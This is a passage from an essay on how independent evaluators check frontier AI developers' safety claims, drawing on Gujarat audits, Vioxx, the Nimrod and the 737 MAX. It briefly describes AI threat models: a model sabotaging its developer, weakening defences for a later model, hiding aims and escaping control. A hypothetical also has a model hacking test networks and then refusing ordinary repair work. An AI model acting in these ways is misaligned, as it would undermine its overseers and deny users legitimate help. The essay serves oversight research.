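METR's best defense is its record of published criticism. It has faulted Anthropic's case on misalignment and its public wording on research speed, and it helped to expose gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. An evaluator that only wanted to please its hosts would probably not have published all this. But in its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports, METR accepted the conclusions that risk was low even though it criticized the arguments for them. Those conclusions may well have been right, but METR's record does not yet show what would happen if it found one of Anthropic's models too dangerous to use.

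Anthropic can reply that its rules, described in the first section, bar outside reviewers with financial or close personal ties to the company. This is close to the standard for accountants that Gyges has in mind. But Anthropic wrote the rules itself, and they apply to individual reviewers, while Gyges is also worried about the reviewers' managers and donors.

Some of the disagreement is over what "check" means. Gyges wants someone who can stop Anthropic, which METR can't do. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that its priority was to develop the science of evaluation. An evaluator without authority can still give legislators and customers better reasons to believe or doubt a safety claim. METR has done so, though Gyges is right that this is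 nothing like bank supervision.

### Whose risks do evaluators look for?

Even when evaluators are free to publish anything, someone else may choose the questions they investigate. Kalkar and colleagues complain that American plans for independent evaluation concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophes. Of the state laws they list, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo independent audits, and those audits cover catastrophic risks. They also cite a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. It would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control that could cause at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

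Most people harmed by AI will suffer something smaller than a weapons attack. Using a model to draft emails hardly needs an independent evaluation, but using the same model to screen job applicants may well need one. Testing whether the model can build a weapon won't show whether it unfairly rejects disabled applicants. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to study such uses where they happen, with red teams that include disabled people and accessibility specialists. Otherwise, they fear, the field will become very good at answering developers' questions but remain poor at answering anyone else's. Several of them work for organizations that might gain business from broader evaluation, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

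There is a good case for putting catastrophes first. METR argues that people could lose control of advanced AI too quickly to respond once the danger was obvious, so the world needs advance warning. An unfair hiring tool does real damage, but its victims can sue, journalists can investigate and the employer can stop using it. Nobody can repair a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. Very few people know how to test whether a model would sabotage its developer, and having them all check hiring tools would waste their expertise.

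That argument depends on somebody noticing the everyday harms. A rejected applicant often doesn't know that a model screened her application, let alone that it rejected thousands of others for the same reason. Funding and training also tend to follow evaluation contracts, so a field that starts with catastrophic risks may never study other harms.

METR can reasonably specialize in the risk of losing control of AI. But it would be a mistake to treat its approval as covering safety in general, or to let developers and evaluators who think alike decide which dangers deserve attention. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which systems need independent evaluation, based on how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the people affected are. Affected people, such as the job applicant, could then at least vote for those making the decision.

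### Can an adverse finding stand without the developer's consent?

One way to test whether critics and developers meet as equals is to ask what would happen to a finding the developer hated. The developer should not be able to prevent its publication or make the critic withdraw it. The finding should also reach people who can act on it, and the developer should have to answer it.

Suppose an evaluator gives the model a week on each of the forty networks and the model gets into six. Under METR's pilot rules, the developer could have read this in its private report and left the pilot before the public learned anything. METR's newer terms at Anthropic give the company no veto, so the conclusion would probably stand. In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk despite the redactions. But Anthropic could still remove the logs that would convince a sceptic.

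An uninvited researcher who found the same weakness in a public model could publish everything, but the Belfer Center's study suggests that the developer might well not respond publicly. Invited evaluators probably have a better chance of being heard because they work alongside the developer's staff, but they can lose that role.

METR's terms at Anthropic therefore come closer to passing the test than its pilot's terms did. They would pass only if Anthropic could no longer end METR's access after a finding it disliked, and had to respond to that finding before releasing the model.

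## What do other industries show about checking safety claims?

Companies in older industries also make safety claims that rest on evidence outsiders can't easily see. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. One experiment and three disasters show in more detail how a check can fail, and the experiment also shows how a regulator repaired one.

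### Who pays the auditor?

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required many of the state's most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. To limit this conflict of interest, the court barred audit firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

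These precautions did not work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same chimneys, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

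The economists and the regulator tested a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- The engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
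- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some still cheated, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. For the argument about METR and Accenture, this suggests that outsiders should ask less about the character of an evaluator's staff and more about who chooses and pays the evaluator.

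The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes a 28 percent cut in air and water pollution. In the published results, however, only water pollution clearly fell, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that honest reports changed what factories did when a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just over the limit.

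Nobody can tell from the experiment which of the changes made auditors honest, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and if nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. So a government that paid AI evaluators from a common fund but still let developers choose them could not count on getting the results seen in Gujarat.

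In Longino's terms, the reform repaired tempered equality, because auditors no longer risked their income by reporting something the factory disliked. It also helped with uptake, because the regulator now had readings worth acting on. Previously, it had only skimmed audit reports because it thought they were unreliable.

In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecking by academic auditors, and it put these reforms into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations of public programmes. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) later ordered random assignment of environmental auditors nationally. But the ministry left fees to later guidelines, and it treats any unauthorized disclosure of information about a project as professional misconduct, so even an auditor who is independent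 of a factory may be unable to tell its neighbours what she found.

The rechecks worked because two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. The experiment dealt with false readings and did not test whether Gujarat's pollution limits were appropriate. Similarly, an independent team that repeated the developer's test on a fifth of the forty practice networks would catch invented results, but not a time limit that was too short.

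Frontier AI also lacks the dozens of interchangeable audit firms that made random assignment possible in Gujarat. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked there, while only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model for sabotage. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that auditors and recheckers might start to collude over a period longer than two years.

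### What Merck knew about Vioxx

An auditor who invents a reading falsifies data, whereas much of the argument over the painkiller Vioxx was about an assumption used to explain the data away.

The drug company Merck compared Vioxx (rofecoxib) with naproxen, an older painkiller, in a trial of 8,076 arthritis patients. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of Vioxx's drug class, the two relieved arthritis about equally well, and Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, which works out to about 20 people and 4 people.

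No patients in the trial took a placebo, so the results could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. This was a background assumption in Longino's sense. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin usually does.

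Merck had reason to doubt the assumption. In March 2000 its head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote to colleagues that the heart problems were clearly there and came from the way the drug worked. Outsiders learned of this email only through later lawsuits.

They had also seen incomplete trial reports. Merck's paper on another Vioxx trial omitted the deaths of some participants. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, quotes the paper's first author, the academic Jeffrey Lisse, as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial and wrote the first draft. He relied on the heart data the company gave him. In 2005 the journal that had published the naproxen trial complained that the trial's paper had left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. The authors answered that these had happened after the cut-off date for counting them.

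Some doctors did raise the alarm. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes how Merck singled out doctors who asked questions and pressured some of them through their deans and department heads, often hinting that funding might disappear. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter on the company's behalf, Heinley (2006) calls any suggestion that Merck acted improperly "simply false" and says that its marketing gave balanced information about the risks. The letter does not discuss the missing heart attacks or Scolnick's email.

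The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the naproxen results in June 2000. Scientists urged it to demand further safety tests, but *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that it asked only for precautions on the label, and the warning about heart attacks was not added until April 2002. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug that month, over four years after the FDA received the naproxen results. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*. Estimates for the United States put the number of heart attacks or similar events at around 100,000, while estimates of deaths range from about 10,000 to as many as 60,000.

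Three of Longino's conditions failed here. Critics could publish in journals but had access to only part of the evidence, so the venues for criticism were much weaker than they looked. Tempered equality failed if a doctor had to consider her department's funding before asking a question. Uptake was very slow because the FDA kept the drug on sale while it waited for better evidence.

Medicine still had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Heart attacks are easy to count, and a placebo trial could settle whether Vioxx caused them, but nobody can run such a trial on catastrophes. The drug also stayed the same for the five years it took to get an answer, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. And Merck needed the FDA's approval before it could sell Vioxx.

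### Can Longino's account cope with commercial research?

In 2007, Justin Biddle used the Vioxx case to argue that philosophers of social knowledge had paid too little attention to the privatization of research. He blamed the flawed research on the drug mainly on institutions that let short-term commercial interests compromise it and proposed an adversarial system of research as one remedy.

His case is awkward for Longino because medicine in 2000 seemed to have what she asks for, including journals, peer review, published standards for clinical trials and a large community of trained critics. Manuela Fernández Pinto makes this objection explicitly. She argued in 2014 that globalized, privatized science exposes limits in Longino's account. In *Commercialization and the Limits of Critical Contextual Empiricism* (2018), she argues that two of Longino's conditions are inadequate guides for current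 research. She thinks philosophers like Longino have not accounted for how much the organization of science has changed in recent decades.

One such change is that drug companies now hire contractors to run trials and plan the publications. *Run the Experiment, Publish the Study, Close the Sale* (Quinn, 2016) argues that this planning inhibits criticism that could change a conclusion. Splitting the work among many firms also makes it hard to hold any of them responsible for a harm they could have foreseen. Something similar could happen with AI evaluation. OpenAI's four partners each study a different part of its work, and it might be nobody's job to report a danger outside all four assignments.

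Saana Jukola draws a more favourable conclusion from the same kind of evidence. In *The Commercialization of Research and the Quest for the Objectivity of Science* (2016), she argues that treating objectivity as a virtue of individual scientists, who reason from data and logic, can't adequately explain what goes wrong in commercial research. A social view explains it better, since a scientist may reason impeccably from data that a company has selected for her. Lisse's account of his own paper fits this well. In *Longino's Theory of Objectivity and Commercialized Research*, Jukola also applies Longino's theory to two biomedical cases and concludes that philosophers have to study the context of research, including influences from outside science.

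Longino can therefore reply that her conditions were not met in the Vioxx case. A company that threatens a critic's funding violates tempered equality, so the case doesn't reveal a gap in that condition. She can add that her account helps people design better institutions. *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science* (Eigi, 2016) uses it for this purpose, as an alternative to Philip Kitcher's model of how a democracy should organize research.

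This reply seems right, but in practice outsiders may be unable to tell whether the conditions are met. In 2001 an outsider who asked whether medicine met the four conditions would probably have said yes, because the evidence that it did not was in Merck's files. A company that controls the data can also conceal how badly criticism is working. Anyone who applies Longino's conditions to a developer has to find out whether a place for criticism exists, who holds the evidence, and what critics have requested but not received. METR's table of redactions gives outsiders some of this information, and doctors had nothing like it for Vioxx.

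Publishing all the data may not be a sufficient remedy. Fernández Pinto (2020) argues in *Open Science for private Interests?* that open science can itself contribute to the commercialization of research. For instance, a company might use everyone else's open data while keeping its own closed. This is a reason to require openness from AI developers, not only from the academics and evaluators who study them.

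### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The judge who led the official review told nuclear engineers in a speech that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

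BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod aircraft, drew up its safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave's review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

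The people involved mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review as saying that writing the safety case became essentially a "tick-box" exercise. BAE Systems left open about 40 percent of the hazards it had listed and left another 30 percent unclassified. It did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented its work. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading the reports.

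Thirty years of flying showed that fires of this kind were rare under past conditions, but the Nimrod's owners drew a broader conclusion from it. That record did not show that fuel couldn't reach the pipe, or that fires would stay rare as the aircraft aged. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the review, mentions several earlier incidents that should have served as a "wake-up call".

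Longino's uptake condition failed most clearly. The parties held meetings where anybody could have objected, and the ministry had standards for assessing hazards and had paid an outsider to be critical. But nobody seems to have expected the safety case to change a decision, so an open hazard didn't worry them as it should have. A developer can't make its claim credible just by naming an outside reviewer. Readers need to know what the reviewer read, what she objected to and what happened in response.

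METR did better than QinetiQ on this point because it read Anthropic's reports closely. But it is still easy to assume about AI what the Nimrod's engineers assumed about their aircraft, that a record of safe use shows it will remain safe. METR could reasonably count months of harmless public use in favour of Claude Opus 4.6, but a developer would be making the engineers' mistake if it relied on that record to be equally confident in a stronger successor.

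The engineers had a much easier task than AI evaluators. A competent inspector can see that fuel near a hot pipe is a hazard, and the review could say with some confidence that proper care would have caught it. Nobody can promise that proper care will reveal whether a model has hidden aims. The aircraft also changed slowly enough to justify four years of work on one safety case, while Anthropic plans a new risk report every few months. The ministry owned the aircraft and could ground them without anyone's permission.

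### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor at a time.

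The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new airliners, but it delegated much of this work to Boeing's own employees. These employees, called authorized representatives, checked designs on the government's behalf while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

According to the US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives knew of this, and none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure,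 and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Tempered equality failed because the people who were supposed to criticize Boeing on the government's behalf depended on Boeing for their living. The venue for criticism failed too, since an objection that stayed inside the company could not reach the regulator. The four-second figure was a background assumption, much like the developer's figure of ten minutes per network. One test had already cast doubt on it, but the people who knew about the test were in a poor position to press the objection.

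The FAA responded poorly even when it had the information. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. China and the European Union then grounded the MAX before the United States did, so it helped that several regulators could act independently.

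Delegation can be reasonable. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than any government office could, and no passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, while regulators relied heavily on manufacturers' staff. After the crashes, Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual representatives and forbade companies to interfere with their work. This partly restored tempered equality, though Boeing still pays the representatives.

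Unlike Boeing's representatives, METR's researchers at Anthropic are not paid by the company and do not have the backing of a regulator. The FAA could ground an aircraft for as long as it liked, and it grounded the MAX for 20 months. Aviation authorities also had solid evidence, because investigators could recover flight recorders from the wreckage and work out which sensor had failed, and anyone with a simulator could measure pilots' reaction times. The FAA had about five years to examine the MAX before certifying it in March 2017, whereas METR had eleven weeks for its November assessment of Anthropic.

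## Which institutional designs would meet the conditions?

A frontier developer today usually chooses its own evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see, and has a say in what it publishes. Most proposals for better checks would give those powers to someone else. They differ on who should have them, and on whether the evaluator should inspect neutrally or argue openly against the safety claim.

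### Giving each job to a different body

An independent verification organization is a body that a government or other authority designates to check AI systems against stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues propose several other bodies alongside it, so that no single body both makes a rule and applies it.

A designating body would decide which organizations may evaluate models, and for what kinds of work. An organization qualified to test AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically qualify to test a model's hacking skill. The designating body would recheck some finished evaluations, choosing a few at random and others because of complaints, but would not evaluate models itself. The body could make an evaluator redo an unsupported analysis at the evaluator's own expense.

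Before testing, the evaluator would record a plan listing her question, the exact version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, her methods and the evidence she needs. She could change the plan later if she gave reasons, and her report would have to distinguish the tests she had planned from those she added along the way. If the plan promised a week on each of the forty practice networks, she could not cut that to ten minutes without explaining why. The plan would help meet Longino's condition of public standards, provided that critics could read it.

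If the developer objected to handing over some evidence, it would have to suggest a substitute. An arbitration authority would make a binding decision on any remaining dispute. The evaluator could also report that she had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer couldn't pass by withholding its logs.

Once the findings were final, the developer would have a set period to fix a problem or dispute it with reasons. The evaluator would retest any fix and check whether it had broken something else. Technical disputes would go to a panel of designated evaluators who had no part in the original work. Kalkar and colleagues adapt this from Britain's financial regulator, which can make a firm pay for a review by an independent "skilled person". Any unresolved issue would stay visible in the record. These steps come close to Longino's condition of uptake, because the developer would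 have to defend or revise whatever the evaluator criticized.

Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing stages of the work. It would pay no more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a friendlier one. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This design serves tempered equality, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that rules of this kind can make auditors more honest. Kalkar and colleagues want the fund to be backed by law because voluntary contributions can stop. Meta, for example, put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions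 about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

The plan is weakest on public venues, because someone like a clinic's network manager might never learn enough about the test to object to it. The developer and the designating body would get the full report, and regulators and courts would get it when they had to act. A business that uses the model would learn what is relevant to its own use. The public would get combined statistics and a short statement of what the evaluation covered, its result and its limits.

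Kalkar and colleagues also describe findings as evidence rather than verdicts, so someone other than the evaluator would have to decide whether the developer may release the model. If no regulator had the power to stop the release, the developer could go ahead even after the evaluator had won every dispute.

### How much an audit can promise

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Like Apollo Research, they think tests of finished products are not enough. The auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, and would choose their own measures of success.

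The proposal's most useful idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which shows readers how much an audit relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the next level, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential material and take fewer of the company's statements on trust. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the two highest levels, and only at the highest could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

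On this scale, no existing audit can fully satisfy a reader who suspects the developer is lying. A good audit today can show that a company's argument holds, assuming the company supplied honest data. That still helps, because many faults in earlier safety claims came from bad arguments rather than lies.

Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit expire automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, and they want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States. They are less definite about money than Kalkar and colleagues, recommending only urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them. Several of those who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could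 expect more work if companies adopted it.

### Paying somebody to argue the other side

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators with no preferred result. An older idea is to give each side an advocate. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the "science court". Scientists would argue opposite sides of a technical dispute and question each other before judges who were scientists from other fields. The judges would publish their findings of fact and leave the policy decision to politicians. A presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea in 1976. The next year the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court for a dispute between farmers and the builders of a high-voltage power line, but the two sides couldn't agree on terms and the court never met.

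Justin Biddle's *Institutionalizing Dissent* (2013) revived the idea, developing the remedy he had suggested after Vioxx. He proposes adversarial proceedings inside a regulator such as the FDA for controversial drugs, both new and already on the market. He thinks a regulator can supply the organized dissent that drug research lacks by giving someone the job of opposing the company. In the Vioxx case, an opponent with access to Merck's data could have questioned early on whether naproxen prevented four heart attacks in five.

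This design supports tempered equality, because the critic would no longer need the company's permission or goodwill. It also gives her a venue to question the company's assumptions directly. But Kantrowitz wanted to separate facts from values, and Longino's work suggests that judges would struggle to do so. For example, whether ten minutes is a fair test depends partly on how much risk of a wrong answer people will accept. Both advocates may also leave out the most accurate conclusion, which could be that the test provides little evidence either way.

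For frontier AI, a funded team could write the case against a safety claim while the developer writes the case for it. The closest example so far is the outside review of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini, reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers worked out for themselves how the model might do harm. Besides direct routes, they described indirect ones, in which a current model, or staff who rely on it too much, weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. A developer that asks only whether its present model could cause a disaster may miss these indirect routes. The reviewers worked from published documents, so a team that could read logs and interview engineers would probably find more.

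A team paid to oppose a claim prefers one result, and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to have no such preference. Opposing teams and neutral evaluators can still work together if different people do the two jobs and readers know who did which. The opposing team should receive the same fee whether or not it persuades anyone, since otherwise it would gain by exaggerating. The neutral evaluators could then check the opposing team's claims as well as the developer's.

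### A public register of findings and answers

A register of challenges to safety claims would give critics a venue and let outsiders see whether a developer had responded. Each entry could contain the safety claim, the finding against it, as much of the evidence as is safe to publish, the developer's answer, and the evaluator's opinion of that answer. A reasoned refusal would count as an answer. Anyone who wants to know how often developers respond now has to search through hundreds of reports and company announcements.

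The US National Transportation Safety Board is a precedent. It investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them. The Department of Transportation has to reply in writing to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and the board publishes whether it finds each reply acceptable. Officials can still refuse a recommendation, but they have to give their reasons publicly.

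An AI register would need an editor to remove dangerous details and combine duplicate objections. If the developer employed the editor, critics would again depend on the developer to record their objections, so the designating body should probably run the register.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Lawmakers have begun to build parts of these designs. The table compares four existing schemes with the main federal bill in the United States.

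| Scheme | Status | Access | Publication | Response to findings | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with yearly audits from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No duty to answer the auditor | No financial interest either way, but the developer chooses and pays |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | No right of access | Verifier's yearly report on its methods and funding | None | Developer may pay but not control the verifier |
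| Connecticut pilot | Law, running from October 2027 to March 2031 | Depends on each verifier's programme | Yearly report to the attorney general | Ignoring a required fix makes the verification useless in court | Verifier must be an independent third party |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in support of a binding law | Adequate access for outside evaluators | Summaries where needed, with full reports to the AI Office | No specific duty to answer evaluators | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
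| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | Unredacted records at any time | Redacted report of the yearly audit | Evaluator must refer an imminent catastrophe to the government | Government licenses the evaluator, but the developer hires it |

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory, under a law the governor signed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But the auditor will check whether a developer has met the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. A developer with a lenient framework could pass without showing that its model was safe.

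The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors good access on restrictive terms. The developer may make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. The developer may also redact the published report if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Auditors recommend improvements where they find the developer has departed from the rules, but the audit section doesn't require the developer to reply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes false statements. The threat of a fine may lead a developer to fix a clear violation, but it doesn't help a critic who thinks the framework is too weak.

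Under California's scheme, as set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers can choose whether to hire a verification organization, and the state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit under the state's standards will be relevant but will not settle the case. Officials must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but they need only consult consumer and labour organizations "as appropriate". The people a model might harm therefore have a weaker claim to be heard than the people who build it.

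A companion law will require auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029, and will let members of the public report them for misconduct. According to the legislature's summaries, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later will have a reason to please it.

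Connecticut will approve up to five verification organizations. In a statement from Fathom, a group that campaigns for this approach, Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield explains that government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts check whether companies meet them. But according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), each applicant will propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, and the state will decide whether to approve it. That falls short of a common public standard because each organization could use a different definition.

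Connecticut's approach to uptake is cleverer because it gives companies a reason to act on criticism even though they join voluntarily. A company may use its verification as evidence when a private person sues it for injury or property damage, but not if it failed to make a correction the verifier required. The state can also withdraw a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious fault in the verifier's methods.

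The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories send the AI Office a report on the risks of their most advanced models and generally bring in independent evaluators. They may skip the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one that is already safe enough, or if they searched properly and found nobody qualified.

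The federal FRONTIER Act would give evaluators more power than any of the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment. If the organization found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. This is the strongest uptake in any of these schemes, but it covers only emergencies. In other cases, the evaluator would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which would write into law the same cost-benefit test that the hospital patient objected to Anthropic using.

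The bill's prospects are uncertain. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced but not passed. Senator Mark Warner has a separate bill that would create a framework for testing frontier models before release (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

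Congress could also remove protections that states have already passed. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits and verification for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name Illinois's law as a target. An earlier draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte limited its restrictions to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Representative Chip Roy called overriding the states a "non-starter", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One national system would spare companies overlapping audits. But regulators who can act separately can catch each other's mistakes, as they did with the 737 MAX, so a weak national rule that replaced a stronger state one could leave outsiders worse off.

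None of the American schemes creates a public register of findings and answers, or pays anyone to argue against a safety claim.

### One claim, from plan to public record

Suppose a country adopted the best parts of all these designs, and the developer with the forty practice networks filed its claim that its programming assistant can't break into a small company's network.

The fund's administrator assigns an evaluator with no ties to the developer. She publishes a plan to build forty new networks, give the model a week on each, and test it with and without the filters that block hacking requests. During a two-week comment period, the clinic's network manager points out that none of the planned networks contains an outdated machine or a password left on a shared drive. The evaluator agrees and rebuilds ten of them. She keeps the layouts secret so nobody can train a model to pass.

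She also asks for the logs of the developer's earlier trials. The developer refuses because the logs would reveal how it trains its models, and offers a summary instead. The arbitration authority rules that she may read the logs on the developer's premises and may publish how many trials there were and how long each lasted. Readers then learn about the ten-minute limit.

Without its filters, the model gets into six networks, five of them among the ten that she rebuilt. With the filters on, it gets into two. The developer disputes one of the six, saying that the evaluator's software had left a way in. A panel that took no part in the test repeats the test and decides that the developer is right, so five successes count. The developer accepts those and strengthens its filters. In a retest, the model gets into none of the forty networks, but it also refuses to help with some ordinary security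 repairs that it used to do well.

Meanwhile, the team hired to oppose the claim notices that the developer advertises the assistant to hospitals, whose networks are much larger than those in the test. The developer replies that it is preparing a separate test, and the team answers that the developer should stop advertising to hospitals until it has the results.

The register now shows a narrower claim, that this version of the model, with its current filters, failed to break into any of forty small networks in a week on each. The entry also lists the five successes without filters, the disputed result and why the panel rejected it, the lost ability to make repairs, and the unresolved objection about hospitals. The claim expires when the developer changes the model or its filters. A small business can see that its safety depends on the filters and ask what would happen if somebody got around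 them, and a hospital can see that nobody has tested the model on a network like its own.

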